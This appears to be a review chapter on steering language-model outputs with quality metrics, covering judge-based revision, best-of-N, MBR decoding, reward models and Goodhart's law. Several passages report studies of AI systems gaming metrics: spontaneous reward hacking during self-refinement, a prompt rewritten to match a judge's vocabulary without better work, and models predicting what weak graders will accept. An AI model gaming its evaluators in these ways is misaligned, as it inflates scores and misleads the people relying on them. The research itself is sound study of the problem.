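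With GPT-4o, the edited prompts raised accuracy from 83% to 90% on a legal classification task, and from 51% to 57% on medical exam questions of a kind the evaluator had not been trained on. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, reached 81% on the legal task and 54% on the medical questions. With at most 100 test questions per task, some of these gaps could be due to chance. Metric interference does not affect the results, because Chen and colleagues counted right answers rather than the evaluator's predictions. A summary has no single right answer, so a version for the trial would have to learn from readers' ratings, which are imperfect.

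### Length as a test of compliance

When a judge gives a low mark to a summary that was supposed to be clear, either the model failed to follow the instruction or the judge was wrong. Length avoids this ambiguity because a program can measure it exactly. If the prompt asks for a 200-word summary of the trial and the model writes 230 words, the length error is 15%.

Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, split this error into four parts. They tested whether models could identify words by having them number every word of a text, and whether they could count by having them give running totals at wider intervals. They tested planning by having models set a word budget for each part of an answer. The fourth part, which they call aligning error, is the gap between a model's own estimate of the length it has written and the target. Counting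 contributed most to the overall error, followed by identifying words and aligning. Planning contributed least, since the budgets added up almost exactly to the target.

A model might therefore divide 200 words sensibly between the trial's aim, methods, results and limitations, but still write 230 because it loses count. This may also be why the word-numbering prompt in *Plan-and-Write* made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more accurate. But in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, frequent counting disrupted the writing, and the models often stopped too early.

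Their remedy is to have a program count the words. The model plans and drafts freely, then rewrites the draft while the program inserts the true word count at shrinking intervals. For a 200-word target, the program inserts it after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on. On news summaries by Qwen2.5-32B, the average error fell from 11.1% to 4.8%.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the length of summaries they had written themselves. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. The researchers then had a program insert the current length at the end of sentences as the model wrote, in a single pass. For summaries of government reports with targets of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B's average miss fell from 61 words to 21. A model judge's quality rating changed little, from 4.95 to 4.93 out of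 5.

On general questions, the same feedback sometimes led models to reach the target length by giving worse answers. So following a metric too closely can lower quality even when the metric has no measurement error. Xiao and colleagues reduced the problem with further training.

Most of these models are small, and all are well behind the current best. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested larger but also older models and found that most were reasonably accurate up to about 10,000 tokens and fell short of longer targets. A current model that can run a word-count program no longer has to count for itself. More generally, showing the model its score while it could still adjust helped more than stating a target. However, a judge of clarity makes mistakes, unlike a word counter.

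### Revising against a judge

Scores can rise a lot when models revise their work after feedback from a judge. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models each produced a project with code, data analysis and a short paper, then revised it twice. After each round, a grader model returned a score and a comment on each of 26 rubric items, along with a report on which scripts had run. The average score rose from 59% to 76%.

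Part of that rise would have come without the feedback. Alexander also let the writers revise twice with the same time but no scores, comments or report, and in another variation gave them all the time at once. The table shows the final scores, in per cent, from the six models that had not written the project.

| Writer | Revised with feedback | Revised without feedback | One long session |
|---|---|---|---|
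| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 | 78 | 85 |
| All seven writers | 73 | 65 | 63 |

The feedback raised the two strongest writers' scores by about one point. With feedback, GPT-6 Luna scored nine points higher than when it revised without feedback, but only two points higher than in a single long session.

A score can also rise because of noise. When the same grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in the last round were smaller than the grader's own variation. A high score also did not mean that a project was sound. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project with a high score, and only simulated data lowered the score substantially. A writer that relied on such a grader would gain few points by repairing the other six. Alexander compared the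 graders with human markers only on students' work, so nobody knows how much better people would have found the revised projects.

An older experiment did use human raters, and their scores diverged from the model's. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. The judge's scores rose well above the human raters' scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

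A second copy of GPT-3.5, which was given each essay without the history of drafts and comments, produced scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. A developer could therefore score each draft of the trial summary with a new copy of the judge that isn't given the earlier drafts or comments.

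Current models still show some of this bias. In Alexander's experiment, models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher on average than other graders did, but the gap varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked itself 37 points above the other graders, and Opus 5.5 marked itself 7 points below them. Using another company's model as judge may not solve the problem, since *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that the errors judges make without a reference answer carry over between model families.

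Revision also tends to make a text longer, and longer texts can satisfy more of a rubric. The median paper in Alexander's study grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, removing a 3,000-word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's rubric score from 0.485 to 0.562 and tripled the length of its briefs. The longer briefs contained more of what the rubric lists, but a reader who needed a short one would be worse off. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers grew longer even when a model repeatedly revised them without a judge, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

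A model can also pick up the judge's vocabulary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a document-review system in which one model rewrote the prompt to raise another model's scores. The new prompt made the reviewer explain its findings in terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the reviewer's precision in finding defects did not change. This is one case from a company's own system, with small test sets, but it is an unusually clear example of a score rising without the work improving.

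Such a prompt does more damage than a single flattering draft. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a trick that arises while a model revises one answer may affect only that answer, but an instruction in a shared prompt affects every later answer. But a person can read the prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one.

Even an honest attempt to satisfy a rubric may achieve little if the rubric lists the wrong things. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, had three models write rubrics for 105 health questions that already had expert-written rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric. The answers also improved significantly on the experts' rubrics only when Claude Opus 5 had written the model rubric, with a gain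 equal to 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed.

Losses on a model-written rubric carried over to the expert rubric much more reliably than gains did. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail a model-written rubric, they lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. A model-written rubric may therefore be more useful for detecting bad answers than as a target. For the trial summary, a model's rubric might include advice on when to see a doctor, while an expert's might include the dizziness figures for both groups. Adding the advice would not raise the expert's score, but a summary rewritten to fail the model's whole rubric would score badly on both. The expert rubrics are also incomplete, and the edited answers may have improved in ways that neither rubric covers.

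Human ratings are scarce in the recent work on revision. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score of human-written research papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after revision on the advice of model reviewers, but model reviewers also gave those scores. *iRULER* (2026) offers better evidence that a rubric can help. People revised their own texts using rubric-based feedback from a model and produced better work. Two English writing tutors agreed closely with the rubric judge's total scores, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Since people did the revising, they could ignore advice that made the text worse.

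Leaving the metric out of the prompt may not hide it completely, because a model may be able to guess how its work will be graded. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested this with programming tasks. Models read a task and a proposed solution, without any tests or scores, and predicted whether a limited grader, such as an incomplete set of tests, would accept the solution. In these experiments, instruction tuning was associated with stronger signs of this ability, even when the models exploited graders less openly. The models were asked directly for a prediction, so it remains unclear how often they make such guesses unprompted, or whether they do so when writing, say, a summary for patients.

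## Selecting outputs and training models by their scores

Describing the metric in the prompt helps only if the generator acts on the description. Selection doesn't require this, because the generator writes several summaries of the blood-pressure trial from an ordinary prompt and a program uses the metric to pick one. Training changes the generator itself, so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring summaries.

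### Best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs. It can work because decoding chooses words partly at random, so one prompt produces different summaries. Translation researchers usually call it re-ranking. They score the candidates with a reference-free estimator because a text that still needs translating has no human reference translation. A new trial report has no human-written summary either, so the developer in the running example needs the same kind of estimator.

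Best-of-N takes N samples and N metric calls. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, estimate the total computation as

2G(P + N·T) + 2E·N·S

Here G and E are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the estimator, P is the length of the prompt, T is the average length of an output, and S is the length of the estimator's input each time it runs. The generator processes the prompt only once, so writing twenty 300-token summaries of a 5,000-token trial report takes about twice as much computation as writing one (11,000 tokens against 5,300). But the estimator processes the report twenty times, so scoring the summaries with a large estimator can take more computation than writing them.

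The choice of N also determines the optimisation pressure, meaning how far steering moves the outputs from what the unsteered generator would write. Researchers usually measure it as the KL divergence, K. For each output, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with steering and its probability without, and then average over the steered outputs. K is 0 if steering changes nothing. For best-of-N, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give the upper limit

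K ≤ ln N − 1 + 1/N

The limit is 2.0 for N = 20 and 5.9 for N = 1,024, so about fifty times as many samples raise it less than threefold.

A softer version of best-of-N picks one of the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). If three summaries score 4, 3 and 2 and β is 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. With a very large β, the method is almost the same as ordinary best-of-N. Aminian and colleagues found that the softer version helps most when the metric is poor.

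### Translation with up to 1,024 candidates

Tan and colleagues tested how far best-of-N can improve translation, using five sizes of Qwen2.5 and increasing N from 1 to 1,024. They selected translations with CometKiwi, a small estimator, and evaluated them with other metrics to reduce metric interference. For six language pairs with plentiful training data, scores on the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. Word overlap with the reference peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

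Four bilingual annotators also rated English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100, using 50 text segments for each model size. The table shows their average ratings. The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
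| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Selection raised the ratings at every size. With it, the 7-billion model matched single translations from the 32-billion model, although no smaller model scored higher than a larger one on word overlap. The sample is small, as the 7-billion model's poor starting score suggests. The annotators rated only the two extremes, so the evidence for steady improvement between them comes from automatic metrics.

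Improving a translation by sampling this much takes a lot of computation. For the same amount of computation, a larger model with few candidates usually did better than a smaller one with many. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. With 8 to 16 candidates, it beat a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model on several learned metrics, using slightly less computation and about a quarter of the memory.

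Selection failed on Icelandic, for which the models had much less training text. Qwen2.5 often switched to Chinese partway through a translation, and CometKiwi gave some of these mixtures high scores. For one sentence about the oversight of prisons, a single sample was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30, while the one selected from 1,024 samples was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. The learned metrics used for evaluation also rose with N. Only the word-overlap and character-overlap scores fell, and they did so for every model except the largest. A developer who checked the results with a second learned metric would have missed the switch to Chinese, which is obvious from looking at the text.

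### Choosing among good candidates

An estimator that can weed out bad translations may still be unable to tell good ones apart. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested this with about 200 English texts for each of two target languages. For each text, they drew eight translations at random from a pool of up to 18 systems, including the leading ones of 2025, and compared several estimators' rankings with human ratings. On the τ scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best estimator reached 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. CometKiwi, which had worked well for Tan and colleagues, reached 0.02 for both. Selection was probably easier in the earlier study because small models produce translations of very uneven quality.

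Wu and colleagues did better with a language-model judge that compares two translations at a time:

1. The judge reads the source and two candidates and names the better one, or declares a tie.
2. It repeats the comparison with the candidates in the opposite order.
3. A candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat.
4. The program returns the candidate with the most points.

Ramon Llull proposed electing people by such pairwise contests in the thirteenth century. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, τ rose to 0.22 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian. The judge picked the best Russian translation 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and at most 17.5% for the estimators with a reported result. For Chinese, it picked the best translation 20% of the time, two percentage points more than the best estimator.

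The second step guards against position bias. When the researchers swapped the order, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts about half the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 10% to 14% of pairs. The comparisons require N(N − 1) judge calls in total, or 56 for eight candidates.

A model can also see its earlier candidates when it generates a new one. *Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared independent translations with a sequence in which the model sees its earlier attempts and has to "translate again for a better version". Without selection, the sequence improved for two or three rounds and then levelled off or got worse. When CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of the estimator, chose the best of 30 translations of each kind, human annotators found the rewritten translations more fluent and better in style, but the independent ones more accurate. Wu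 and colleagues suspect that the source influences the model less as the conversation grows. Showing the model only its latest attempt made the quality more stable on one automatic metric. For a medical summary, where accuracy matters more than style, independent samples look like the safer choice.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also compares the candidates with one another, but it looks for similarity. It uses a metric u that normally compares an output with a human reference, and lets the other candidates take the place of the reference. If H is the set of candidates, the method returns

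h* = argmax over h in H of (1/|H|) Σ u(h, y), summing over all y in H

Suppose the generator has written three one-sentence summaries of the trial:

- A: "The tablet lowered blood pressure a little but made more people dizzy."
- B: "Blood pressure fell slightly on the tablet, and dizziness was more common."
- C: "The tablet lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes."

The metric might give these similarities, from 0 to 1:

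| | With A | With B | With C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

MBR returns A. The false claim about strokes appears only in C, which makes C less similar to the others. A reference-free scorer might well have scored C highest for its clear message, and best-of-N would then have returned it. But MBR selects the most typical candidate, which may not be accurate. If two of the three summaries had claimed the tablet prevents strokes, MBR would probably have returned one of those.

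*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) tested MBR with 1,000 candidates per sentence. Professional translators marked the errors in English–German translations, giving 5 points for each major error and 1 for most minor ones. Beam search, the standard method at the time, averaged 2.03 points per sentence. MBR with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, averaged 1.57 or 1.66 depending on the version. MBR with YiSi, which compares word vectors and is not trained on ratings, averaged 2.45, worse than beam search. The result also depended on the generator. When a weaker translation model supplied the candidates, switching from beam search to MBR with BLEURT lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6.

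The researchers also re-ranked the stronger model's candidates with two reference-free estimators. The top-scoring translations were rated 4.05 and 3.44, against 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR. Some of them were almost unrelated to the source sentence. MBR would have penalised such outliers, but an estimator that scores each candidate separately has no comparable protection. Re-ranking worked for Tan and colleagues four years later, probably partly because both the estimators and the candidates were better.

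The drawback of MBR is the amount of computation it needs. Comparing every candidate with every other takes N² metric calls, or a million per sentence for 1,000 candidates. Freitag and colleagues found that comparing each candidate with only five others, chosen at random, still gave much better BLEURT scores than beam search. That reduces the number of calls to 5,000.

### Guiding each token

All these methods score candidates only once they are complete, when every one may contain the same mistake. In an example from Koneru, a paragraph begins with "Department of Homeland Security". The German name needs a capitalised adjective, but the translation model divided its probability between two correct beginnings of that word, so an incorrect lower-case beginning was more probable than either. None of the 25 most probable complete translations had the right name, so re-ranking them could not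 help.

Koneru's method applies a quality score while the model is still writing. Ordinary estimators can't do this reliably, because their developers trained them on complete texts, and an unfinished sentence may look bad even if it could still end well. Koneru therefore trained a copy of the translation model to label each token good or bad, using translations in which experts had marked the errors. At each step, beam search keeps five partial translations and considers the most probable ways to extend them. The program ranks the extensions by

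α × (average log-probability of the tokens) + (1 − α) × (average log-probability that each token is good)

and keeps the best ones. On English–German paragraphs, this raised the score on XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric, to 88.95, compared with 87.79 for re-ranking 25 complete translations. When Koneru split the paragraphs into sentences, the advantage shrank from 1.16 points to 0.38, since a short text gives the model fewer chances to go wrong early. These results come from automatic metrics only.

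The next table compares the costs, taking N = 20 and summaries of 300 tokens.

| Method | Texts written | Metric or judge calls | Calls in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | N | 20 |
| Pairwise judging in both orders | N | N(N − 1) | 380 |
| MBR | N | N² | 400 |
| MBR with five comparisons each | N | 5N | 100 |
| Token guidance | 5 in parallel | about 25 per token | about 7,500 |

The calls require different amounts of compute. For token guidance, the estimator can reuse its earlier computation on a partial text and process only the newest token, whereas a language-model judge processes the whole source each time.

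### Training on scores

The simplest way to train on a metric is to filter the training data. The developer could generate twenty summaries for each of 1,000 trial reports, keep the highest-scoring summary of each report, and train the generator to imitate them. The generator then learns to produce in one attempt roughly what best-of-N would have picked from many. Meta used best-of-N outputs in this way to train Llama 2, an open model from 2023.

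The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger version. To train an open translation model, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each source text and filtered them with a reference-free version of the metric MetricX. To save computation, the team first tried just two translations of each candidate source text, one using the most probable words and one with some randomness. It kept the source texts for which the random translation most outscored the other, because these seemed most likely to benefit from more sampling.

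In reinforcement learning, the generator learns from its own attempts. It writes several summaries, the scorer rates them, and the training program makes the above-average ones more probable. After many rounds, the generator could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is to maximise

E[m(x, y)] − λK

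where the first term is the expected score, K is the KL divergence from the starting model and λ sets the size of the penalty. If π₀ is the starting model, the best possible solution is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(m(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two summaries are equally likely at first and score 0.9 and 0.7. With λ = 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 55%. With λ = 0.1, it ends up with 88%. A small penalty therefore turns a modest difference in score into a strong preference, whether or not the difference reflects true quality.

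Preference optimisation pursues the same aim without scoring new attempts during training. The developer samples several summaries of each trial beforehand, and the metric's scores determine which of two is the preferred summary, y⁺, and which the rejected one, y⁻. Rearranging the solution above expresses each summary's score as λ ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for all summaries of one trial. The constant cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known method of this kind, uses this to minimise

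−ln σ(λ[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected summary to the preferred one. In the standard version, a pair with scores of 82 and 81 counts as much as a pair with 95 and 40, so the metric has to order individual pairs correctly. Gehrmann points out that a metric can rank whole systems well and still fail at this.

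Aminian and colleagues describe best-of-N, reinforcement learning and preference optimisation as different ways to approximate the same penalised objective, but their results can differ a great deal in practice. Tan and colleagues reproduced a reinforcement-learning method for English–Chinese translation and compared it with best-of-N selection. When the only reward came from a larger model in the CometKiwi family, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored below the untrained one on all five evaluation metrics. Choosing the best of eight translations from the untrained model raised all five scores. The trained 7-billion-parameter model improved on the three learned metrics and got worse on the two overlap metrics. This was one reproduction of one method, and nobody rated the trained models' translations.

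The Google team filtered the data, then trained TranslateGemma with five rewards at once: an overlap score, a model that marks individual errors, a judge of naturalness, a general reward model and MetricX. MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs, but this result involves metric interference because the team had used MetricX both to select the training data and as a reward. Scores on COMET22, a metric that played no part in the training, also rose, from 83.1 to 84.4 for the largest model.

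Professional translators then compared the largest model with its version from before this training, in ten language pairs. In seven, they found fewer or less serious errors after training. English–Marathi, for example, improved from 4.7 error points to 3.1. The two pairs with German as the target language changed little, although the MetricX error score for English–German had fallen by about a quarter on another test set. Japanese–English got worse, from 11.6 points to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names. The team compared only the finished models, so these ratings don't show how much filtering and reinforcement learning each contributed.

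Training on a narrow reward can improve one quality at the expense of another. *RLMR* (2025) trained models for creative writing. When the reward depended only on whether a text met the constraints in the prompt, instruction-following rose from 74.8% to 83.9%, but a writing-quality score fell from 6.14 to 5.73. Adding a reward for writing quality gave better results. In a human evaluation of 200 items, the combination also did better than a reward for writing quality alone, including on content quality.

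### Reward models as quality metrics

Reinforcement learning often scores outputs with a reward model, which is also a quality metric because its score stands in for human judgement. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared. They commonly assume that people prefer A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score. They can then use the score to train a generator, select among its outputs or evaluate them.

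Gehrmann traces how research on reward models and metrics became separate. In the 2010s, researchers on translation and summarisation used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards, and the models learned to write disfluent text that overlapped with the reference texts. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem. Meanwhile, other researchers developed reward models for games and robotics and later applied them to language models, citing little of the earlier work.

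To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and used keywords to classify the works they cited. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. Papers on reward models cited their own field in almost 40% of cases. Keywords are a rough guide to a paper's subject, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

Gehrmann also tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with only 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models where the task is to pick the better of two translations. On difficult English–Chinese pairs, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. It also beat GPT-4o on translations into German, 68% to 61%, but did much worse on translations into English. The benchmark's makers had called for more sophisticated methods for such cases but had not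 tried any translation metric.

Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but not to merge. If everyone trained and evaluated with the same few scorers, a rising score would be weak evidence of better quality. Reward models must also cover more than most metrics, because they may have to reflect a company's own rules about which requests a model should refuse.

General reward models are poor at judging prose. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. The standard type of reward model matched the human annotators' preference in 52.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. Much of these models' apparent skill therefore seems to come from detecting errors.

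### A reward model for writing quality

A specialised reward model can do better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built one using a dataset of 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by expert writers, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They used 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs to train a small model to rate single paragraphs and to choose the better of two.

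On a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, the model agreed with the human choice 74% of the time. OpenAI's o3 reached 64%, a general reward model 60%, and GPT-4o 41%, largely because it chose machine-written text over human writing. The 74% average somewhat overstates the new model's ability, because the model was almost perfect on one large set that pairs machine-written with human texts but at chance level on ordinary users' preferences. A commercial detector of machine-written text, not trained to judge quality, reached 65% overall.

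A test with professional writers is more informative. It began with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each draft, the procedure was as follows:

1. A version of the same language model, with extra training on the experts' edits, found weak phrases and rewrote them. It did this twenty times, producing twenty edited versions.
2. The reward model scored the draft and all the edited versions.
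3. The researchers discarded any version that scored below the draft.
4. They kept the highest-scoring version and one picked at random from the rest.

Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the random edit and the best edit, with three writers judging each set. The best edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among the edits rather than from editing itself, even though the random edit also had to score higher than the draft.

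Across all pairs of texts, the experts preferred the one with the higher score 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores were more than one point apart. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the difference was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. A developer could use the size of the difference to decide when to trust the selection, for instance by keeping the original draft unless an edit scores a full point higher.

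Selection can't supply content that none of the candidates contains. If all twenty summaries of the blood-pressure trial leave out the dizziness, the selected one will too. Chakrabarty and colleagues examined a related problem by having language models write 50 literary passages from descriptions of about 30 words and again from descriptions of about 180. With the short descriptions, the models' median scores were between 4.8 and 6.6, compared with 8.9 for the original passages, which were by award-winning authors. With the detailed descriptions, the newest models reached about 7.0, while creative-writing students given the same details reached 8.6. The researchers concluded that all the language models they tested wrote poorly without good original content.

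A retrained version of the reward model, not human raters, scored the texts in this comparison. Its new training data gave paragraphs by five prize-winning authors the maximum score of 10. The test passages include work by the same five authors, so a large gap between them and the language models is unsurprising. The language models also date from 2025 or earlier. The gain from detailed prompts, which serve much the same purpose as a plan, is easier to believe because it comes from comparing texts by the same models.

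### Removing the metric afterwards

Selection leaves the generator unchanged, so if the developer finds that her scorer favours summaries that omit side effects, she can simply replace the scorer or stop selecting. However, she has to generate and score twenty summaries for every request. Training takes more work at the start, but afterwards she needs only one summary per request. The metric, including its mistakes, then influences everything the model writes until she retrains the model or goes back to an earlier version.

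The effects of a reward can also spread beyond the outputs it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a training reward for a playful style, which the company applied only when the prompt asked for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, such mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the data for a later round of training, where models learn by imitation.

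OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool's prompt to suppress these mentions.

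## Why optimising a proxy can lower the quality it measures

The goblins came from a reward that favoured something nobody had meant to reward. Quality can also fall while the score rises. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

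### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart arises because every metric measures quality with some error. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of twenty summaries of the blood-pressure trial, she selects both for quality and for errors that raise the score. The summary she keeps is therefore usually worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric.

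Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces texts unlike those used to validate the metric. Suppose the scorer learned from summaries of 100 to 250 words, and readers preferred the longer ones. It may still add points for length at 600 words, when many patients have stopped reading. Here the scorer learned too simple a rule, but a measuring instrument can also fail outside its range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and considers the extremal one harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

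Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer acts on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Careful writers may be more likely to explain the word "placebo" and to get the dizziness figures right, so a scorer could learn to reward the explanation. Once the developer tells the generator to explain "placebo", every summary does so, and the explanation is no longer a sign that the figures are right. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simpler example of a teacher who changes pupils' test scores, which does not teach the pupils anything.

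In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the metric. If a hospital pays a contractor for each summary that scores above 80, the contractor may find phrases that raise the score and put them in every summary. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

### When the metric's errors are well behaved

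In a simple model of the regressional variant, a draft's score is m = q + e, where q is its quality, measured in standard deviations from the average draft, and e is the metric's error. If q and e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is higher than the 0.56 of the best judge that Cachola and colleagues tested.

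Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score. A draft that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. For best-of-16, the calculation is as follows:

1. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages about 1.77.
2. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.
3. Half of that is quality, so the winner's true quality averages about 1.25.

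With 16 drafts, the optimisation pressure is K = ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. With 1,024 drafts, the score rises by about 4.6 and quality by about 2.3. The gap between score and quality widens as drafts are added, but quality does not fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal errors. When both averages are zero, it is

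E[q | m] = m · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

Best-of-N therefore raises quality by the metric's correlation with quality times the expected maximum of N standard normal values. For 16 drafts, a correlation of 0.56 gives a gain of about 1.0 standard deviation. Even the 0.16 that Cachola and colleagues found for the Flesch-Kincaid formula would give 0.28, if the same correlation held among drafts of one summary. With errors of this kind, a poor metric gains little from the extra drafts but does not lower quality on average.

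A developer who knows the two variances can correct for the lag, and *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome for this reason. In the example, she would halve every score. This gives her an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change the ranking, so she still picks the same draft.

Some scoring errors don't affect which texts are selected. Wahi points out that if a scorer adds the same constant to every text's true quality, it still ranks the texts correctly. Errors matter when they correlate with the kinds of text that optimisation makes more common.

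### What makes quality fall

Suppose one draft in a hundred claims the tablet prevents strokes. Its true quality is −2, but the scorer gives it an 8 because the message is clear. All other drafts are as in the previous example. The table shows the average result of best-of-N.

| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 5.5 | −0.1 |
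| 256 | 7.7 | −1.7 |

Quality peaks at about 12 drafts. With 64, there is a 47% chance that at least one draft makes the false claim, in which case the scorer picks a draft that makes it. The developer sees only the middle column, where every increase in N looks like progress. She probably wouldn't find the problem by testing single drafts either, because the scorer is badly wrong about only one in a hundred.

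Quality can also stop rising when the proxy's errors are independent of quality, if some of them are very large. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied this by letting quality vary evenly between 0 and 1 and adding independent errors from different distributions. When the probability of an error fell exponentially with its size, stricter selection raised quality to a plateau, which they call weak Goodhart. When errors followed a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common, quality rose, then dropped sharply and ended where it would have been without selection. They call this drop strong Goodhart.

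The drop occurs because power-law errors that exceed a given size tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to that size. To score above a high threshold t, a draft of quality q needs an error of at least t − q. A worse draft needs a larger error to pass, so when it does pass, it tends to do so by a wider margin. Among the drafts that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. At a still higher threshold, differences in quality between 0 and 1 hardly affect which drafts pass, and those that pass are no better than drafts picked at random.

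El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this that, when the correlation between metric and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half, or roughly best-of-2. For 0.99 it is 14%, or best-of-7. Keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which is far higher than any text metric reaches. Yet human ratings rose when Tan and colleagues selected English–Japanese translations from 1,024 candidates, so their metric's errors can't have been the kind that make such strong selection counterproductive.

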